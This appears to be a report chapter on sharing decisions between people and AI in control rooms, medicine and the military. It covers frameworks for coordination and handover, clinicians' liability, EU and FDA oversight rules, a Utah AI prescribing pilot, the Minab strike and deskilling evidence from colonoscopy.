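*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduces the demands of teamwork to three that an engineer can design for: observability, predictability and directability. Each applies to both the human and the machine, as in this invented example of a railway dispatcher working with rescheduling software.

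| Requirement | What the dispatcher needs | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see which trains the software is about to reroute | A record of the trains the dispatcher has promised to hold |
| Predictability | To know that the software will usually favour express trains | A reliable forecast of what the dispatcher will do at a busy junction |
| Directability | A way to close a route or change the priorities | A way to warn the dispatcher or request a decision |

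Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. Accept-or-reject advice provides little of either, because the operator sees the software's plan only once it is finished and can reject it but not change it.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide only enough of each quality to support the work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The qualities can also conflict. Klein and colleagues warn that when software keeps adapting to its operator, it becomes harder to predict, which may discourage the operator from adapting to it.

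Johnson and colleagues also distinguish between help a partner needs and help that only improves the result. They build on Fong's design for a robot that could ask its operator whether the objects ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. The operator could therefore improve the robot's decisions without watching it constantly.

These principles are plausible, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. Johnson and colleagues applied their method in a disaster-robotics competition with 26 teams, where a good result could reflect the engineers' skill as much as the method. Some of the 2004 assumptions are also out of date. Klein and colleagues observed then that few machines could interpret what their operators said or did. Language models can now follow much of what people say, though interpreting a busy controller's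 silence is still difficult.

### The Joint Control Framework

To design this kind of coordination, an engineer needs to know who does what and when. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) develops the Joint Control Framework from cognitive systems engineering. The framework divides the control of a process into six levels. The examples in the table come from air traffic control.

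| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | A routine crossing or an emergency flight |
| 5. Effects | The goals | Keep aircraft apart and delays short |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs between goals | A shorter route against a wider safety margin |
| 3. Generic | The general plan | Turn one aircraft to avoid the other |
| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this case | Turn this aircraft at this point |
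| 1. Physical | Objects and their movements | Positions on the radar screen |

The analyst draws six parallel lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right. Dots on the lines mark each moment when a person or machine perceives something, decides or acts. Lundberg and Johansson call the result a score because it resembles written music.

A score shows where an operator has to do extra work to get from one level to another. One of their examples is a design for managing drones over a city. The operator sees a map of congestion and sets a limit on it, and the software decides which drones may take off. Here the information, the decision and the action are all at level 4. If the screen showed only the individual drones, the operator would have to estimate congestion from level 1 information. An operator who could control only individual drones would have to work out which ones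 to ground to reduce congestion.

The opposite problem arises when an operator doubts the software's overall plan and wants to check the details. The screen then has to show how the plan follows from the positions of particular drones. These differences would not show up on a scale of automation.

When Lundberg and Johansson published the framework, they had not yet used it in a complete design project or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods.

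### Two aircraft on crossing paths

*Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) uses the framework to design an exchange between a controller and highly automated software. The software handles individual conflicts, mostly at levels 1 to 3, while the controller sets goals and coordinates with others, at levels 4 to 6.

Two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are at the same altitude on paths that will bring them within five nautical miles of each other. The software detects the conflict and compares the possible solutions. The most efficient is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would bring it within 0.8 miles of the neighbouring sector, which another controller manages. Aircraft must normally stay at least 2.5 miles from the border. A left turn would be safe and within the rules, but longer.

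The neighbouring controller could allow an exception, but the software has neither the authority nor the means to ask for one, so it has to consult its own controller. Nylin and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The software could ask whether it may turn SAS123 right by a certain number of degrees, but the controller would then have to study the radar to find out why the turn was necessary and what was wrong with it. Alternatively, the software could present the trade-off that the controller has to decide. It would ask whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rules allow, and add that this would solve a conflict efficiently and that it has detected no conflicting traffic on the other side.

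Both questions rank the same on a conventional scale of automation, since in each case the software suggests a solution and the controller approves or refuses it. The second works better because it concerns something the controller can judge, and the controller can supply what the software lacks by phoning the neighbouring sector.

The question must also come at a good time. The software works out the last moment when the turn would still have the intended effect, then subtracts a fixed period for the controller to think. It also avoids asking too early, because the conflict might resolve itself. Between these limits, it looks for a moment when the controller is less busy. If the controller agrees and gets permission, the software turns SAS123 right. If the controller refuses or doesn't answer, or if no suitable moment comes, it turns the aircraft left.

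Nylin and colleagues adapt the timing of the question to the controller but keep the question's level constant. This is a sensible way to reconcile adaptability with predictability, because the controller always knows what kind of question to expect.

The episode comes from a design study, not a trial. The researchers scripted the aircraft's movements in a simulator and assumed that the software could measure the controller's workload. They intended the method only for non-critical situations, where a missed question makes the work somewhat less efficient but no less safe.

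### Showing the limits of the work

Even a well-phrased question from the software can be based on a mistake. For example, if the software has overlooked an aircraft beyond the border, it will mislead the controller by reporting that there is no conflicting traffic. **Ecological interface design** displays the constraints on the work, including physical limits and human rules, so that a person can judge a proposal against them. Designers first analyze the process at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, and the display shows how these levels are connected.

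For the two aircraft, such a display might draw a ring of possible headings around SAS123. One colour would mark the headings that bring it too close to KLM456, and another those that break the border rule. The right turn would be marked in the second colour, and the left turn would be unmarked. The controller could see that only the border rule rules out the right turn, and that a colleague can waive that rule. The controller might also see a third heading that the software had not proposed.

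The display differs from an explanation of the software's reasoning because it describes the airspace and would be useful even if the software were switched off. Controllers can compare any plan with it, including their own. But it can show only constraints that its designers anticipated and that sensors or databases record. If a storm is missing from the data, the display will show clear space where the storm is, much as the pilots' flight planner treated an uncertain forecast as fact.

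Mussi and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. Ecological interface design helps determine what to display and how, and the Joint Control Framework helps determine when. A controller deciding about the border rule may need to see only the trade-off at first, with the ring of headings available if something seems wrong. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is still limited on how greater transparency affects operators' speed, workload and awareness of the situation.

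### Three ways to share control of a network

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic management with the organisations that run them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three modes of sharing control.

| Mode | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Gathers and combines information, and may suggest options | Carries out every action |
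| Joint human-AI decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the person | Does the same, with communication in both directions |
| Full AI-based control | Carries out self-contained tasks | Directs the tasks and steps in after a fault |

They do not recommend one mode for every situation. Railway companies, for instance, are exploring two modes for rescheduling trains. In one, software reschedules trains automatically while supervisors adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, a dispatcher and an AI assistant both propose changes and check each other's proposals.

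GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a power grid control room, uses only the first mode. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several different plans for relieving congested lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues present it as an example of Tim Miller's evaluative AI. But in the version they describe, operators could not enter their own plan and compare it with the others, and that ability is a large part of what evaluative AI is supposed to offer.

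They want GridOptions to prove reliable before operators try the more advanced modes. This is prudent, but success in the first mode would not show that the others are safe. An operator who carries out every action always knows what has been done, but when a person and an AI both act on the grid, each can disrupt the other's plan even if both plans are good. Operators would need to test that coordination directly, for example in a simulator, and neither of the project's two papers reports such a test.

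Mussi and colleagues suggest making the person a "director" who gives instructions to several AI agents. An operator might tell the agents to reduce the load in one region by 20%, and the agents would work out which generators to start and where to send the surplus. Mussi and colleagues argue that this would keep people more engaged than passive monitoring. It might, if the director has real decisions to make throughout a shift, but if the agents rarely need instructions, the director will be back to passive monitoring.

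The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws similar distinctions. According to SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, EASA has defined six levels of AI by how much human agency and oversight remain. Two of the levels concern teamwork. In **cooperation**, the AI helps a person achieve the person's own goal, and tasks are divided in advance. In **collaboration**, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal, maintain a shared understanding of the situation, and can change their strategy and the division of tasks as they go.

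The exchange about SAS123 is closer to cooperation, because the controller and the software have fixed roles and the software prompts the controller only when it reaches the limit of its authority. AI4REALNET's joint mode is closer to collaboration, which is more flexible but requires much more communication, and the person may be less sure which tasks are currently theirs. Fixed roles may be better for a busy controller.

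### Taking over

In any of these arrangements, a person may have to take over work the software was doing. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) defines an authority transition as the process of changing from one static state of control to another. The word "process" matters because a driver can switch off the automation in an instant but may take much longer to understand the situation.

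Klein and colleagues give the example of ice building up on an aircraft's wing, so that one side produces less lift than the other. The automation can compensate, but the crew doesn't notice it doing so. When the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over too late or be unprepared for how the aircraft behaves. Klein and colleagues call this a bumpy transfer of control and report that it has contributed to several accidents and incidents. An alarm at a fixed threshold often doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to sound too early to be useful or too late to help.

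A person taking over needs to know more than the current state of the process. In the icing case, the pilots need to know that the automation has been correcting for uneven lift, how strongly, and how much correction remains. In a control room, the operator also needs to know what the software has already tried and which options are still open. Nylin and colleagues point out that working this out can take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

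Mussi and colleagues describe a way to calculate how late a decision can come. The **last time to decide** is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Subtracting the time the person needs to understand the problem and choose gives the latest useful moment for a handover:

$$t_{\text{handover}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{action}} - t_{\text{person}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a power line will overheat and disconnect automatically at 14:30, and the operator needs five minutes to understand the problem and decide what to do.

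| Action | Time to take effect | Last time to decide | Latest handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a reserve generator | 20 minutes | 14:10 | 14:05 |
| Reroute power by switching | 5 minutes | 14:25 | 14:20 |
| Discharge a battery | 1 minute | 14:29 | 14:24 |

If the software works on the problem alone until 14:15, the operator can no longer use the generator. The other two actions are still possible only because the operator needs just five minutes. An operator who has not been following events and needs 15 minutes would be too late for all three.

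Software should therefore ask for help when it begins to have difficulty, before it fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a proposal by Marot and colleagues for a grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. However, brittle software may not detect its own difficulty. Keeping operators informed throughout also helps, because they can then take over faster even when the warning comes late.

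Designers can also limit the harm if nobody takes over in time. On the railways that Mussi and colleagues studied, the signalling works independently of the rescheduling system, so a poor rescheduling decision can cause delays but should not cause a collision. For SAS123, the fallback is a slightly longer flight. A grid operator facing an overloaded line may have no harmless fallback, because automatically disconnecting the line to protect it can overload other lines and start a blackout.

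## Who holds authority and who answers for the outcome

A grid operator who takes over from software two minutes before a power line disconnects has full authority over the network but almost no chance to use it. If a blackout follows, investigators will still ask what the operator did in those two minutes. The operator has to answer for the outcome even though most of the practical chances to change it passed before the handover.

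### An override that exists on paper

A hospital's policy may allow clinicians to dismiss any sepsis alert, but a clinician has to examine the patient and read the chart to have good grounds for doing so. A clinician who gets six alerts in an hour and needs ten minutes to check each one has no time for anything else, and will probably accept or dismiss some without checking.

The clinician also needs to know what information the software took into account. For example, a doctor who suspects a drug reaction needs to see whether the software has a record of the drug before deciding whether to ignore its risk score.

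Even a clinician with time and information may lack the hospital's backing. Suppose the hospital asks clinicians for a written reason when they dismiss an alert but not when they accept one. A clinician who understands how this affects the record will accept some alerts without believing them, because if a patient dies after a dismissal, the record contains a signed explanation that turned out to be wrong, whereas if a patient dies of excess fluid after an acceptance, it shows that the clinician followed the protocol.

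This is Woods's double bind, and organisations that defend doctors against claims now warn of it too. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes one of them, Medical Protection, as saying that "Clinicians could be left in a bind". Either choice could lead to a legal claim if the patient does badly.

Some of the people with the most authority may never appear in a patient's record. A manager who changes an alert's threshold could affect more treatment decisions in a month than one doctor makes in a year.

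### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and then left them to handle a confusing emergency.

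Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that when software recommends and a clinician approves, the clinician's job can shrink to a quick check that the answer looks sensible. The clinician may not understand how the software reached its answer and has little control over that process. But the law still treats the decision as the clinician's, which makes the clinician a **liability sink**, someone who bears legal liability for failures that began elsewhere. In England and Wales, a court could well find the clinician solely negligent even when the underlying fault was a software defect.

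AI meant to assist physicians could increase their legal liability and emotional strain, according to a brief by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin, reported in Medical Economics (2025). The researchers warn that this could lead to more burnout and more medical errors unless health systems and lawmakers act.

Doctors already rely on laboratory machines and drugs whose workings they can't check. A bad result does not by itself make them negligent, because a court asks whether they acted reasonably. This standard protects clinicians less when a tool is new, because nobody has settled what reasonable use looks like, but the problem may shrink as professional bodies write guidance.

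Patients can also sue manufacturers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so a patient harmed by defective software does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When a hospital employs the doctor, the hospital or its insurer often pays the damages, but the doctor may still face a finding of negligence and an investigation by the professional regulator.

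Another objection is that the operator sometimes did make a serious mistake. The crew of Flight 447 held the nose up through a long stall, and a complete account of the crash has to include that. The crumple zone concept is a useful warning against ending an inquiry with the operator, but it does not show that the operator was blameless.

Removing all liability from clinicians would also give them less reason to check the software's advice. A better arrangement might make developers answer for defects, hospitals for thresholds and staffing, and clinicians for how they used the time and information they had. Some lawyers favour pooling the risk, so that injured patients receive compensation from a common fund without first proving who was at fault.

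### Measuring what the person contributed

It would help to know how much a person affects the outcome before assigning blame. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested a way to measure this using information theory. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome.

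Let $Y$ be the software's output, such as "alert" or "no alert", and $X$ the action the person then takes. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The person's responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $H(X)$ is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the software's output. The ratio is the share of the initial uncertainty that only the person's own contribution resolves.

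Suppose software assesses 100 patients and raises an alert for 50. The clinician also treats 50, but not always the same ones, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit.

| Treated with an alert | Treated without an alert | Uncertainty left, in bits | Clinician's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 49 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0% |

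The responsibility score falls quickly as the clinician agrees with the software more often. A clinician who disagrees with it in one case in 50 scores only 14%, although hospital policy might describe them as the decision-maker in every case.

Douer and Meyer compared three versions of human responsibility. The theoretical version is the responsibility a perfectly rational person would take, given how good the person and the system are. The measured version comes from what people do, and the subjective version from how much they feel they contributed.

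In their first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Every student worked with a weaker system, which was right 69% of the time, and a stronger one, which was right 87% of the time. Students with the easier task could tell the items apart as well as the stronger system could, and students with the harder task could do so as well as the weaker system.

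| Person and system | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker person, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker person, stronger system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger person, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger person, stronger system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory predicted behaviour fairly well except when weaker students used the stronger system. These students should have followed the system almost always, but they overrated their own ability and kept nearly four times as much influence as was ideal. As a result, they took more responsibility for the decisions but distinguished good items from bad less well than the system did alone.

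The students sensed roughly how much they were contributing, as their felt responsibility closely tracked their measured responsibility across the conditions of both experiments. But how responsible they felt depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had influenced the result. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves.

In the second experiment, 30 other students did the harder task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One used a balanced threshold. The other was more sensitive and flagged about 80% of items, so only half of its red lights were correct. Measured responsibility was 43% with the balanced system and 85% with the more sensitive one, compared with theoretical values of 12% and 73%. Designers can therefore shift much more responsibility onto users just by making an alarm more sensitive,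 without telling them about the change.

Clinicians may behave differently from the students. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do, and no patient depended on their choices. The measure is also an average over many cases, as Douer and Meyer stress. It can't show how much a doctor contributed to a particular death, which is what a court has to decide.

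### Why influence is not enough

The measure detects whether a person's actions differ from what the software's output would predict, but not whether the person had good reasons. In the first row of the sepsis example, a clinician who tossed a coin for each patient would still get a responsibility of 100%, because the coin tosses don't depend on the software's output. In the last row, the clinician would score zero whether they examined all 100 patients carefully and agreed with excellent software every time, or clicked "accept" without looking.

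Reasons are central to the philosophical account of **meaningful human control**. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) explain these conditions and try to make them usable by engineers.

The first condition is *tracking*, which means that the human and the machine together must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. For example, a dying patient may have refused intensive treatment. If software summons the rapid response team whenever the risk score passes a threshold, and nobody can enter the refusal in a way that stops the call, the system fails this condition even if a clinician is watching.

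The second condition is *tracing*, which requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it might have. The coin-tossing clinician would fail both conditions, despite having all the influence.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from these conditions. Designers should define the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate, and the people and the AI should have compatible representations of the task. The AI's actions should have explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The fourth property, which applies directly to liability sinks, is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A hospital that can't give its night staff time to check alerts should therefore take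 more of the responsibility.

The account also has weaknesses. Doctors, patients and managers may disagree about which reasons are relevant. A distant software engineer might satisfy the tracing condition while everyone on the ward misunderstands the tool. There is also no agreed test for "meaningful", whereas Douer and Meyer's measure gives a number that a hospital could calculate from its records. A very low number is a good reason to find out what clinicians do before they click, though it does not show that they are careless.

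### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by its Annex I, which include medical devices.

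Sepsis software will usually have until the later date to comply, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that decides whom an emergency department sees first might have to comply earlier. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would amend the list in Annex I, so the rules could also change again.

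The new duties do not apply to systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old sepsis alert with poor oversight for years, while a new competing product would have to meet the standard.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The table shows what these abilities mean for a clinician who has just received a sepsis alert.

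| Ability | Can the clinician exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Partly. Training can cover known limits, but one clinician sees too few cases to notice a decline in accuracy |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, but awareness may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only if the screen shows what produced the score and what data were missing |
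| Disregard or reverse the output | Yes for an alert, with enough time to check. A call to the response team is harder to take back |
| Intervene or stop the system | Usually not alone, and switching it off leaves staff without warnings they may rely on |

The list also covers missed cases poorly, because they give the clinician no output to interpret or reverse. Overseeing them requires looking at patients who triggered no alert, which is a task for the hospital rather than for a doctor responding to a screen.

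The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. In the trial with physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course, planted errors still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on the companies that provide AI, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital may use well-designed software on a ward where nobody has time to question it.

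Article 26 partly covers this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For sepsis alerts, "support" ought to include enough staff to examine flagged patients. The Act sets no minimum time for these examinations, though, and an inspector who looks only at policies and training certificates could approve a hospital whose clinicians never manage to override the system.

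### What the FDA expects a clinician to review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is non-binding guidance, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

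Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and support a professional's judgement without directing it. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

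For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the clinician be able to see:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it uses, and the quality those data must have
- a plain account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data

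These requirements are sensible, and the last would help the doctor who suspects a drug reaction, because the screen would have to show that the software had no record of the drug. In one of the agency's examples of a product that fails the requirements, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its makers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases. It still counts as a device because the clinician can't see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which factors mattered most.

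A sepsis alert still counts as a device, however good its explanations. The FDA considers that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, and that automation bias increases with urgency. Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example of software that remains a device. SepsisLab would probably count as a device too, since it forecasts risk over four hours.

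Such software is still allowed, but its developer must satisfy the FDA's requirements for devices, as Johns Hopkins did before its sepsis system received clearance in May. The agency in effect accepts that a hurried clinician is a poor safeguard and relies more on checking the product itself. That seems right for sepsis. But state malpractice law, not FDA clearance, mostly determines who answers for a harmful decision in the United States.

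The boundary between regulated and unregulated software is also unclear. The FDA would leave alone some software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart problem within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A recommendation for an infection that might become sepsis by the next morning could be classified either way.

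The guidance also favours lists of options over a single directive, although it allows a single recommendation when only one choice is clinically appropriate. Lists do not guarantee more independent judgement, even though they appear to leave the clinician more authority. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses were especially likely to follow the AI's mistakes, and physicians in the sepsis-treatment experiment did best with a single recommendation.

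### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

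In the first stage, the physician can stop any prescription. In the second, the physician can only correct one that the patient may already be using, and in the third, no doctor will look at most patients' cases. By then the arrangement is traded control, within limits set by the people who chose the list of drugs.

The early stages provide limited evidence of safety. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and if they found none among 500, it could still be about 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians would notice every error. A weekly sample is even worse at finding rare problems. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would find about one such error a year on average.

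This schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, since mistakes will rarely be dangerous and patients can stop the treatment, though some topical acne drugs are unsuitable during pregnancy. It would be reckless for sepsis, where a single wrong decision can kill within hours. The count should also restart with each new version of the software, because 500 good decisions by the old version are weak evidence about a version with different faults.

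Responsibility should move with authority. A physician who approves a prescription can reasonably answer for it if they had time to read the case. By the third stage, it would be unfair to blame the supervising physician for a prescription that never appeared in the sample. Nolla Health should answer for the system's decisions, and the physician for the quality of the checks. Utah's regulators share some responsibility, since they decided how much checking was enough.

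### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

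The AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

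Even if a human made the final decision, it could still be unclear who was responsible. Douer and Meyer discuss an imaginary operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a weapon whenever a light comes on. The operator is formally in control but has no information except the light, so the approval adds nothing. If the officer who approved the Minab strike saw only the outdated record that the software used, even a careful review might not have caught the mistake.

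The speed of the campaign doesn't show how much checking took place. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single officer no time for a serious review. But if 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war began.

Who is responsible also depends on which of the three reported causes is correct. If the intelligence was out of date, the people most responsible are those who maintained the target records and those who allowed strikes without a fresh check. If someone warned that the building was a school, the organisation failed to act on correct information, which is a failure of tracking in the philosophers' sense. If people relied too much on AI, the commanders who set the pace and the officers who approved targets would have questions to answer, as would the developers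 if the display made weak evidence look strong. More than one of these explanations could be true.

The EU's oversight rules would not apply here, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much time and independent information a person needs. To assign responsibility for Minab, investigators would have to establish how old the intelligence was, who received the warnings, what the software displayed, and how much time the approving officer had to check other information.

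## Keeping human skill when the AI does part of the work

Every way of sharing a decision with an AI requires someone who can judge a case without the software. A person who has lost that skill gains little from having time and independent information. People acquire the skill mostly by doing the work, so a decision aid that takes over part of the work may weaken it.

### The ironies of automation

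Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how operators in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits can lose their skills when automation does the work. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long time only monitoring the automation, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

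Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. It develops through use too, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Monitoring does not solve the problem. Designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

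Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant manually for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of a plant with frequent alarms get practice anyway, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

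*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker and also pays staff to practise finding errors themselves. When the checker improves, practice prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation cuts it. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and still find the cut worthwhile.

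| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures illustrate the model and do not come from a real workplace. Staff who have lost skill can catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss by lowering their threshold for flagging an item. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%.

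### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrongly

Greengrass distinguishes three kinds of harm, which Berzin and Topol introduced together in 2025. **Deskilling** is losing an ability. **Never-skilling** is failing to develop one because the AI did the work that would have built it. **Mis-skilling** is learning something false from the AI's mistakes. For example, a clinician whose software keeps missing sepsis in patients without a fever might come to believe that sepsis always causes a fever.

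Never-skilling can affect senior staff too. A consultant who first sees a rare disease after the AI has already named it may never learn to recognise it. A single test might not distinguish this consultant from one who once knew the disease and forgot it. Greengrass predicts that the one who forgot would relearn it faster.

According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is the easiest of the three to notice and, in principle, to fix, because earlier results show what the person could once do and the remedy is to restore the missing practice. Mis-skilling is probably the hardest to notice, because the clinician feels competent and the AI's output matches the mistake.

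### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

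*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software arrived in late 2021 and was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, detected growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

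This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the records do not show, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

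Other results are hard to explain by a general loss of skill. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Most of the fall in detection without AI came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reasonably calls the study a contested first signal.

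If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues discount other trends over time because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same reasoning makes it less likely that their skills faded that fast. Their explanation is that people used to AI become less motivated and focused without it.

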